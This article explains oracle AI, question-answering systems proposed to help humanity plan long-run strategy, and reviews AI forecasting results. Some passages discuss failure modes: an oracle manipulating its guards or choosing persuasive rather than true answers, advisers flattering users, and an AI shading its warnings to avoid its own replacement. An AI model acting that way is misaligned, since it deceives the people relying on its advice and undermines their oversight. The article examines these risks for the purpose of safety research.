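# Oracle AI for long-run planning: how a question-answering AI could help humanity choose its strategy, and how it could fail

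## What an oracle AI is and why it was proposed for long-run planning

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The term usually refers to systems well beyond human experts in ability, because the idea's appeal is getting superhuman judgement from a machine that has very little room to act. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has long hosted the debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

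Some researchers have suggested using such a system for advice on decisions whose consequences last for decades or centuries, such as whether to permit a dangerous technology, what powers to give a new international body, and who may settle other star systems. Several of them expect the hardest of these decisions to arrive together with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They hope question-answering AI could help people cope with the changes that AI in general will bring.

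### Four kinds of system

The usual definitions come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes oracles from genies, sovereigns and tools. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives in the world. A tool is a system that was not designed to behave as though it had goals; Bostrom's example is Excel.

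Suppose a government worries about engineered pandemics. It could ask an oracle how likely a pandemic would be under each of two draft treaties, and then negotiate one of them itself. It could instead order a genie to reduce the risk, which the genie would do by whatever means it found. A sovereign with a standing mandate to protect humanity would need no order and would decide for itself how much attention pandemics deserved. A tool would be like the disease-modelling software epidemiologists already use, but more capable.

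Narrow oracles already exist. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as an oracle for arithmetic and the search engine as a very partial oracle for general knowledge. Planning over centuries would need a much broader oracle. Bostrom notes that anyone able to build an oracle for every subject could probably also build an AI that understands human intentions reasonably well.

The categories overlap. In *Superintelligence 15*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) places the four types on two scales, one for how far a system acts on a set of preferences and one for how much control people keep over what it does. An oracle can then be a kind of tool, or a kind of genie if its builders make it pursue goals under tight constraints.

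Most of the disagreement about oracles comes from that ambiguity, which the word "agent" helps to pin down. An agent is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014) illustrates the difference with two machines that help someone make paperclips. One searches for a plan that would yield many paperclips if the person carried it out. The other searches for a string of text that would yield many paperclips if the person read it. The first may well return a plan so unappealing that nobody follows it, because it doesn't select plans for persuasiveness. The second will tend to return persuasive text, whether or not it is true. Both would pass as oracles because they communicate only in words, but only the second is an agent towards its reader, since it selects text for its effect on that person. Restricting a system to answering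 questions limits how it can affect the world, but doesn't determine how it chooses its answers.

An oracle does its reasoning with a predictor, a trained component that assigns probabilities to statements, such as a 30% chance that a given treaty is still in force in 2060. People judge a predictor partly by its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a predictor is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events to which it gives a 30% chance occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A weather service that announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but of little help in choosing a day for a picnic.

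Predicting also differs from advising. The LessWrong entry reports a classification by Luke Muehlhauser, based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, in which a predictor takes a body of data and produces a probability distribution over future data, while an advisor answers the question of what people ought to do. According to the entry, an advisor would require solving the whole problem of making an AI share human values, since nobody can say what people ought to do without some account of what matters. A planning project therefore has good reason to rely on prediction, with the machine estimating the consequences of each option and people supplying the values. The division is less clean in practice. An answer about the consequences of a constitution has to leave nearly all of them out, and Bostrom observes that an oracle for open-ended questions would need some measure of which truthful answers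 are the most informative or appropriate. Limiting the answer to a yes, a no or a probability avoids that difficulty, but makes the answer's usefulness depend more on the question.

### The case for an adviser that does not act

The argument for oracle AI begins with decisions that people may be unable to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on issues such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, races for resources beyond Earth, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

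Space settlement shows how final such a decision could be. Delaney and Taylor, in *A nightwatchman on every probe*, point out that no central authority could punish a settlement for a violation across millions of light-years. They develop a proposal to put a superintelligent guardian on every departing probe to enforce a narrow universal code, and they concede that this has its own dangers, including lock-in and the same failure in every copy. With or without guardians, the policy would be very hard to correct once the probes were on their way.

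People could respond by postponing irreversible changes. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that risk forcing civilisation onto one trajectory, for instance by making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. But people would still have to judge which events carry that risk and decide what to do when the delay ends.

Human foresight is a weak basis for long-run planning. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) says that opinions about the future usually come from intuition and pundits, that even experts are often poorly calibrated, and that proper scenario planning takes workshops and a lot of expert time. Specialists who put numbers on long-run questions have to rely on judgement. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover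 a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it allows a decisive strategic advantage. There is no set of comparable past cases to check these estimates against.

If AI can speed up technological development, the argument goes, perhaps it can also speed up our understanding of where the technology leads. Whether it can is an empirical question that the definition of an oracle doesn't settle. A system could be superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at judging how a treaty will fare in sixty years.

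If an AI has the necessary foresight, it may be safer to have it only answer questions. An agent with superhuman foresight and slightly wrong goals would use that foresight against the people it was meant to serve. An adviser with no goals about the world would have no motive to distort its answers, so its errors should be unintentional, and people can look for and correct them. People would also keep the decision. They could reject a recommendation, seek a second opinion, or try a policy on a small scale first. Bostrom makes a similar point about machinery. Letting a superintelligence control manipulators directly would be somewhat faster and more convenient than having it print a blueprint for its owners to inspect, but he doubts that this is worth giving up the stronger containment.

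Few would dispute the premises that some choices are irreversible and that people foresee their results badly. Two other premises are much more contested: that an adviser can be both very capable and free of goals, and that the people reading its answers could tell good ones from bad. An adviser could also arrive too late to help with an irreversible choice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave these challenges to future AI systems.

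### The 2012 paper and *Superintelligence*

Early academic work on oracles focused more on containment than on planning. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, start from the worry that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to possibly flawed goals. Researchers had found it considerably harder than they expected to prevent this in general. The paper therefore takes up the narrower problem of whether people could safely control and use an AI that only answers questions.

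Even limiting an AI to answering questions turned out to be difficult. "Thinking Inside the Box" examines physical confinement, ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, the problem of programming a system to do nothing but answer, rules for what to ask it, and the psychological weaknesses an oracle might exploit to manipulate the people guarding it. It concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". This supports choosing an oracle over an unconfined agent of the same ability, but gives much less support to building either.

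Two years later, Bostrom gave a fuller argument for making the first superintelligence an oracle. An oracle needs only a fairly simple goal, which is to give truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise limit its impact on the world. Its builders might restrict it to designated resources, such as a stored snapshot of the internet and a fixed number of computational steps. They could also confine it more thoroughly than a machine that has to move about and build things. But Bostrom warns that programmers would have to define "impact" and "designated resources" using their own understanding of the physical world. A superintelligence might discover that this understanding was mistaken, much as chemists discovered that phlogiston does not exist, and it would then be unclear what the original instruction required.

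He also argues that oracles, genies and sovereigns ultimately make the same things possible. A person can use a genie as an oracle by commanding it only to answer questions. An oracle can stand in for a genie by printing step-by-step instructions, or even a genie's source code. The three differ in the safety precautions they allow, and oracles compare well in this respect.

Even so, Bostrom does not rank oracles first. An oracle would give its operator enormous power, and the operator might be corrupt or foolish. A sovereign, if its builders got its goals right, could be impartial between people and groups and could resist later attempts to capture it. He is also sceptical of tools, which Holden Karnofsky had advocated in 2012, using Google Maps as his example. Bostrom argues that a general-purpose tool would need very powerful internal search, which could produce agent-like behaviour that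 nobody planned. In that case, he would prefer an openly designed agent whose goals people can inspect. The objection also applies to oracles, and later designs try to address it through training. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero, is a predictor that learns to explain data and does not pursue outcomes.

### Advisers for governments and publics

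Recent proposals replace the single confined machine and its few trained operators with many AI advisers, available to both officials and ordinary people. These advisers would have a particular strategic role.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber discusses the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable successors and progress accelerates rapidly. He sets three conditions: people trust their AI advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and the advisers share enough common ground to rely on one another's reasoning. Under these conditions, he argues, the advisers would advise against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if it really is dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around their advice.

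He sketches two ways this might happen. In the first, everyone has an adviser, most people stand to lose from a runaway race, and each person learns that others with equally good advisers have reached the same view. A very large majority then know they are a majority, which he expects to carry more weight than a poll or a petition. In the second, governments take the advice. Each understands what its rivals can do and how they would respond to sabotage or a sudden lead, and the advisers suggest hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement.

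The second story depends heavily on which game the governments are playing. In a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate provided the others do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the others do. Shared and accurate advice can solve a stag hunt, because the only obstacle is doubt about the other players. In a prisoner's dilemma, accurate advice to one government alone is to keep racing. The suggestions about verification therefore matter more than the warning, since an agreement that the parties can check and enforce changes what each would gain by breaking it. Goldhaber comes close to this point in a follow-up post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, where he fears that users of different models will get conflicting advice, that some groups will race while others hold back, and that a stag hunt will become a prisoner's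 dilemma.

He also worries that advisers might flatter their users and reinforce what they already believe, and that developers have a commercial interest in training away any concerns about AI development. People may be unable to confirm that strategic advice was wise, and building trustworthy advisers may take longer than building merely clever ones. He insists that developers must not build in the conclusion he hopes for, because people would not trust an adviser with a fixed answer to the main question, and the scheme depends on that trust.

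The follow-up post quotes Wei Dai's suggestion that strategically competent AIs might recognise that self-improvement is too dangerous and help convince people to pause. It also quotes David Mannheim's observation that an AI that works on its successor guarantees its own replacement, and so has an incentive not to do that work. Warnings from such AIs might be sound, but a system that warned people in order to bring about a pause or avoid replacement would be choosing its words for their effects. It would then be an agent by the definition above, rather than an oracle, and its readers would have to ask whether the warning reflected the evidence or the system's interest. A comment under the post points out that AI training depends on plentiful data and feedback, which are available for games, mathematics and programming but not for long-horizon strategy. The skill that long-run planning most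 needs may therefore be among the last that AIs acquire.

Forethought's programme is more modest and closer to working software. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people should speed up the development of AI tools that improve judgement and coordination, and that getting them even slightly sooner could be decisive. Forethought's *Design sketches* describes three such tools for strategic awareness. A forecasting service would turn a loosely worded question into several precise ones, gather past cases and current information, and return probabilities with an explanation. A scenario planner would simulate the main actors step by step, run the same situation hundreds of times under different choices, and report which factors changed the outcome. An analysis tool would use public sources to suggest the likely motives behind a reported action.

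Developers can score the forecasting service and train it on the results once its questions resolve. The scenario planner lacks this advantage, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and checking a plan that spans a century would take longer than a working life. Forethought's best guess is that such tools would do more good than harm, particularly if many people have them, but it considers this judgement worth revisiting because schemers could use good foresight too. It also acknowledges that the challenges may prove insurmountable even for people who can see them clearly.

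People are already asking the kind of question these advisers would face. Leading technologists have called for deliberately slowing frontier AI research, and Parrack, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the United States could slow down while racing China. He answers "probably", because the country has about nine times China's computing power for AI. He sees most of the risk in combinations of failures, such as slowing down while export controls break down.

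If a government took the same problem to an oracle, an official would first have to turn the worry into a question with a definite meaning. The predictor would assign probabilities to the possible results, and the system would turn those into an answer that the official could read. Other people, perhaps with other machines, would check the answer as far as they could, and then ministers would decide. In this case the forecast would start to affect events before the government acted, because a forecast that slowing down is safe makes a slowdown more likely, and rivals who learn of the forecast may change their own plans.

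## Turning a long-run strategy into questions

An official who wants an oracle's help with a long-run decision must first turn the decision into questions. Suppose a government is deciding whether to sign a treaty restricting synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers or make on benchtop machines. Synthetic DNA could help a skilled person assemble a deadly virus. From the start of 2028 to the end of 2077, the treaty would allow only licensed suppliers in member states to make long strands, and would require them to screen every order against lists of dangerous sequences. "Should we sign?" contains several questions, which make different demands on the oracle.

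### What a planner can ask

Some of the government's questions are plain forecasting, such as how much DNA-printing machines will cost in 2040. To answer them, the oracle needs to know past trends and assign well-calibrated probabilities to where they lead.

The government also wants to compare what would happen if it signed with what would happen if it didn't, which takes a model of cause and effect. The governments that sign such treaties may be the ones facing the greatest threat, and a system that merely extrapolated from past signatories could mistake that threat for a result of signing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of LawZero's Scientist AI, a design that lets people ask about the consequences of an action separately from whatever usually accompanies it.

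An official might go further and ask how to stop anyone from making a deadly virus. The system then has to search through possible plans, predict the results of each and select one. It also has to account for conditions the official didn't state, or it could recommend closing every biology laboratory. Selecting plans by their results adds dangers, because the search may favour methods that nobody wanted.

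Finally, the government has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. For example, how much medical research should it give up for a lower risk of a pandemic? To answer that, the system would have to give advice as well as predictions, so it would have to get its values from somewhere.

"Thinking Inside the Box", the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, divides questions more simply into predictions, which concern what will happen, perhaps under some supposition, and problems, which call for a way to bring something about. It recommends asking narrow questions, preferring answers that people can check and solutions they can reverse, publishing the questions in advance, and asking only those that a supermajority approves. Narrowness and checking make a harmful answer less likely to pass unnoticed, and reversibility limits the damage if one does. Publication and the supermajority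 make it harder for a small group to use the oracle for its own ends.

The paper contrasts asking for a better bulldozer with asking for a new world economy. Engineers can test a bulldozer on a building site and scrap it if it fails, but nobody can test a world economy like this. Its faults might take a generation to appear, and by then people could not simply return to the old one. Most of what a civilisation would want from a long-run adviser is more like the economy. In the treaty case, a government following the rules could ask whether 100 states will ratify by 2030, but not "How should humanity govern biotechnology until 2078?", because that question is broad, its answer can't be checked for decades, and the resulting advice is likely to be hard to reverse. Planners who keep to the rules therefore have to break the strategy into small predictions and combine the answers themselves.

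Publishing the answers is a separate difficulty, because some questions about a treaty concern how to defeat it. Inspectors and terrorists would both like to know which disguised orders get past the screening. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player may be unable to compute a best strategy alone, and an AI gives both the same advice. They prove that in almost every such game, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. Under a standard conjecture about computation, finding the attacker's strategy from scratch is harder. So if public advice always shows the defender her best strategy, it also helps an attacker with at least her computing ability to find his.

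They make the same point about information with a game in which a treasure is hidden in one of two places. Each player searches one place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each expects half. If only the defender learns where it is, she expects three-quarters, since the attacker guesses wrong half the time and leaves her all of it. If both learn where it is, each expects half again. In another of their games, the AI helps the defender if it reveals part of what it knows, but not if it reveals everything.

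These results apply mainly to inspection and evasion, because treaty-making as a whole is not a game of pure conflict. The 2012 rule concerns publishing questions, so a government could publish its question about evasion and keep the answer secret, but then outsiders couldn't check it. Scientist AI includes a layer that can withhold an answer when the predicted harm of releasing it is too high, but this would leave the inspector as well as the evader without help.

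### The treaty as eight questions

Here is one way to divide the decision into predictions that people could eventually settle.

| Question | How people would settle it | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 100 states have ratified by the end of 2030? | The treaty secretariat's public list | Whether the members make most of the world's synthetic DNA |
| In 2035, will fewer than 5% of suppliers ship a disguised dangerous sequence? | Inspectors place test orders with 200 licensed suppliers | Unlicensed suppliers and secret state laboratories |
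| Will inspectors find a member state in breach by the end of 2040? | The inspectorate's published findings | Cheating that nobody detects |
| By the end of 2040, will a machine that prints strands of 10,000 DNA letters sell for under $5,000 in 2028 money? | Catalogue prices, adjusted with an official inflation index | Home-built machines, and threats that need no synthetic DNA |
| Will an engineered pathogen kill at least a million people by the end of 2050? | A majority of a panel appointed by the World Health Organization (WHO) | Near misses, smaller attacks and outbreaks of unknown origin |
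| How many new vaccines will regulators license from 2040 to 2049? | The American, European and Chinese registers, counting each vaccine once | Research that nobody began, and how much each vaccine helps |
| Will the treaty bind at least 80 states at the end of 2060? | The secretariat's list | Whether those states still enforce it |
| At the end of 2077, will most people live in countries able to deliver a new vaccine within 100 days? | A WHO exercise held that year | Whether 50 years of restraint were worth the cost |

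The government would ask about the pandemic, the vaccines and the machines twice, once assuming it signs and once assuming it doesn't. Only one assumption will come true, which makes the answers hard to score.

Each row replaces something people care about with something they can measure. Organisers of forecasting contests do this routinely. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* tells readers to replace a question about whether Congress will do a good job with one about whether its approval rating will pass 40% on a given date. The new question has a definite answer, but a legislature can be popular and still govern badly. Precise questions also take work to write. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) captures the worry that AI systems might take administrative power away from people with a criterion that any one of five events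 would meet. One of these is AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

"If we sign" is ambiguous because the treaty could be written with or without penalties. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports research by Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties have often missed their intended outcomes, except in trade and finance, and that enforcement is the main feature negotiators could change to make them work better. A forecast that averages over versions with and without penalties would be a poor guide to either. "If we don't sign" is also ambiguous, because a country could stay out and still pass the same screening rules at home. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* notes that many tobacco policies have worked at national level, but that this doesn't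 show whether adopting an international treaty was an effective way to get them. The government should compare signing with the best thing it would do otherwise, and the question has to state what that is.

A criterion may also become impossible to apply as time passes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that examined historical long-range forecasts, points out that a government agency may stop reliably measuring a variable before the forecast can be checked. The criterion for 2077 depends on the WHO still existing and running exercises. The question-writer can name substitute sources or appoint a panel to interpret the spirit of the criterion, but using a panel brings back some of the judgement that the criterion was meant to remove.

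There is some evidence that questions with such distant dates can be worth asking, for the right variables. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives the scores on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that forecasters always gave higher probabilities to the cases where the event occurred. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Both groups found border changes harder to predict. The scores may be high partly because the questions were easy, and the forecasters may have been unusually good. Nuclear status also changes slowly and keeps roughly the same meaning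 for decades. So does treaty membership, unlike the price of a DNA printer or the list of things people will be able to do with one.

A government can't wait until 2077 for an answer, so it has to use the answers to nearer questions as early signals. McCaslin and colleagues developed a way to choose these signals. They asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, which earlier events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of that risk.

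Suppose a forecaster gives the engineered pandemic a 4% chance. She would raise her estimate to 8% if suppliers do badly in the 2035 test, which she thinks is 20% likely, and lower it to 3% otherwise. Her average shift is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6 percentage points. Proof of a secret state weapons programme might raise her estimate to 40%, but if she thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance of finding it, the average shift is about 0.07 points. By this simple measure, the question about test orders is over twenty times as informative.

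McCaslin and colleagues found that, by their own measure of this kind, their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, which suggests that popularity is a bad way to choose questions. But only eight people rated the questions, and the advantage for questions about 2050 to 2070 was not statistically significant. The measure also records how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will.

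Which questions are worth asking also depends on whose mind the answers are meant to change. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics who mostly found different questions informative, so investigating one group's uncertainties would often not persuade the other. Supporters of the treaty might want to know about attacks, while its opponents want to know about abuse of the inspectorate, which the table doesn't cover. Whoever writes the list of questions therefore decides which side gets the evidence it wants. A partial remedy is to test how well people judge questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict what other forecasters will say about matters that resist objective scoring, including how much a question would reveal. These scores reward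 agreement with skilled peers, who could all miss the same thing.

### The objectives and options that nobody listed

People are bad at listing what they want. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to write down their objectives in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked every relevant item on a prepared list of 28. Those who completed the task correctly, 62 in all, ticked an average of 13.6 items and had thought of fewer than half of them unaided. About 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one. Two further studies and a case at a high-tech firm gave similar results. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), by the same researchers, attributes the omissions to thinking too narrowly about the range of objectives and not deeply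 enough within it.

A government has more people and more time than a student filling in a form, but it also has more objectives it could overlook, and it is choosing partly for citizens who are not yet born. An oracle could help by preparing a list of objectives. Officials would still choose from the list, much as the students did, but the oracle's list would also influence what they thought about.

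Missing options are harder to notice than missing objectives. Every row in the table is about a world where this government signs this treaty or one where it doesn't. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 paper on law, argues that in principle no new treaty is necessary, because the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already provide a legal foundation. States would only need to clarify that these require screening, though the paper expects even that to be difficult to agree on. Perfect answers to all eight questions would not mention this alternative.

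Some safety measures make the problem worse. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a fixed list of permitted answers. This limits its ability to manipulate people, but also makes it hard for the oracle to point out that the best option isn't on the list. If the list included "none of these", the oracle could tell the government to keep looking, but not where. Officials could instead ask an open-ended question about what else they should consider. That is probably one of the most valuable questions to ask a strategic adviser, but it breaks the rule about narrow questions.

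### Accurate answers that people can use

An open question also brings back the problem of getting an informative answer. If the government asks what will happen after it signs, the oracle could reply that some laboratories will close and others will open, which would be true but useless. It could also produce ten thousand pages of correct predictions that no minister could read. A helpful answer selects the few consequences that bear on the decision and puts them in terms the reader understands. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that this is why even an oracle confined to predictions would need a good grasp of human concepts. It would have to know what people mean by a pandemic, and that they care more about who dies in one than about mask sales.

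In 2012 it was unclear how anyone would give a machine that grasp. Language models have since acquired much of it from text. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents read news articles and company forecasts, draft questions about the future, add precise criteria and reject weak drafts. This left 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. Based on a human check of 100, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound enough to settle, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The agents also settled the questions, with about 95% accuracy.

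A system like this could have written the table above, and would probably have done it better. But all of its questions were due to be settled within about three months, too short a time for institutions or the meanings of words to change much. Even so, three of the 100 could not be settled because the data never appeared, in one case due to a US government shutdown. Such problems would be far more common over 50 years.

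The study also suggests that clear questions are now easier to get than relevant ones. Outside forecasters accepted about three-quarters of a separate sample of 149 questions. They turned down most of the rest as trivial or uninteresting, and only 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A model can have an accurate concept of "pandemic" and still select facts that please the reader or are easy to state. Scientist AI can return a probability along with the intermediate statements behind it. Those statements would help an official see why the oracle predicts that the treaty will fail, but not whether the official had asked about the right kind of failure.

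### Questions of value

Suppose the oracle has done everything well. It predicts a 3% chance of the engineered pandemic by 2050 if the government signs the treaty and 4% if it doesn't, and 60 new vaccines in the 2040s if it signs and 75 if it doesn't. Signing would then save at least 10,000 lives on average, since the pandemic would kill at least a million people, but it would also mean 15 fewer vaccines. The government could ask for more predictions, such as how many lives those vaccines would save. But it would still have to decide how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a steady loss, and people alive now against people born in 2070.

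Bengio and colleagues deliberately exclude such matters from their predictor's guarantees. They separate established facts in the training data, such as measurements and proofs, from things that people have said. They record "torture is wrong", for example, as something a certain person said. Philosophers disagree about whether moral sentences can be true or false, but everyone can agree that the person either said the words or did not. The predictor can therefore learn from moral argument without its builders taking a side in that dispute, and without being rewarded for repeating moral views that are common in the text.

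The accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value. If moral claims do have one, Scientist AI has, according to the paper, "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth", any more than human scientists do. The system is also designed to consider, for each claim someone makes, the hypothesis that the claim is true, so someone could presumably ask it for the probability that signing the treaty is right. No measurement or proof supports such a number the way experiments support a number about viruses, but a reader could easily mistake it for the same kind of result.

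Others hope for more from AI here. If AI systems come to reason about ethics as well as the best human philosophers, they could work through arguments in months that would take people generations, at a time when politicians would otherwise be deciding in a hurry. But a well-meant system could lead people to mistaken values without anyone noticing, because a moral conclusion can't be tested against events. Systems from different companies might also lead their users to different values.

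An intermediate option is to turn the moral question into a prediction about people. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 paper, offered prizes in a post called *Contest* for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for one of the designs were to ask what humans would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves, and Wei Dai's were the most useful of these. The government could similarly ask what a citizens' assembly would conclude about the treaty after studying it for ten years.

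The answer's value depends on a disputed question in ethics. If the right policy is simply the one people would endorse after careful reflection, a good prediction of that reflection would settle the matter. If there are moral facts that people could miss however long they reflected, the prediction would be evidence at best. Either way, someone has to choose the assembly's members, reading material and voting rules, and these choices could change the result. Asking what people in 2077 will think of the treaty doesn't avoid the difficulty, because after 50 years of restrictions they may approve of them because they grew up with them.

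## How well AI systems forecast and give strategic advice

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast decades ahead or advise on what to do, the two abilities a long-run planner most needs from them.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain:

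- If it rains, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it stays dry, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 on average if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she says 90% to sound more confident. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability earns the best expected score, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

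### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continually updated test that asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Software generates half of the questions from data such as share prices and conflict records. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off political or technological events. In the first comparison, which used 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

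By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The superforecasters' median forecast still had the highest overall score on the main leaderboard, 69.3, according to *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*, a post by the AI forecasting company Lightning Rod. The scale is a version of the Brier score on which, as Epoch AI explains, 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems was small enough to be due to chance. For the best of these systems, from the British startup Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap that large would be unsurprising between equally good forecasters. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

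However, the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and to different questions from the ones the AI systems answered. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

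ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, shows that the benchmark measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts are due. On these questions, it therefore compares how superforecasters did against 2024 markets with how AI systems did against 2026 markets. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, the comparison understates AI progress. The superforecasters' overall score also depends heavily on a small sample, since their 57 resolved market questions count for as much as their 521 data questions.

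The same analysis found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. A system could have beaten most of its rivals by copying the price. But a government planning for the long run is unlikely to find a well-informed market to copy when it asks, for example, whether its DNA treaty will still bind 80 states in 2060.

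### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and machines on the same questions at the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in which 173 bots answered 297 questions about events due between January and May 2026, such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the platform, answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus used the other 198 to pick the ten best bots. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared the two teams.

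For a question that resolves yes, the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability the bot team gave and *p* is the probability the professionals gave. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
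| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figure and notes that the improvement since spring is too small to be significant.

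Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. The rules may partly explain this. The professionals had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' work. Adding bots to a team helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

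Much of the bots' improvement comes from better language models, but some comes from the scaffold, the ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and handles its outputs. Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters out anything outdated or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

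On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Cup as a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, open to the public. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the four-month season, which included questions on topics such as the price of Brent crude. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent under 150 hours on it.

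Luck can greatly affect results over fifty questions, and the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. The professional tournament is therefore better evidence, and it suggests that AI systems and professional forecasters perform about equally well over a few months.

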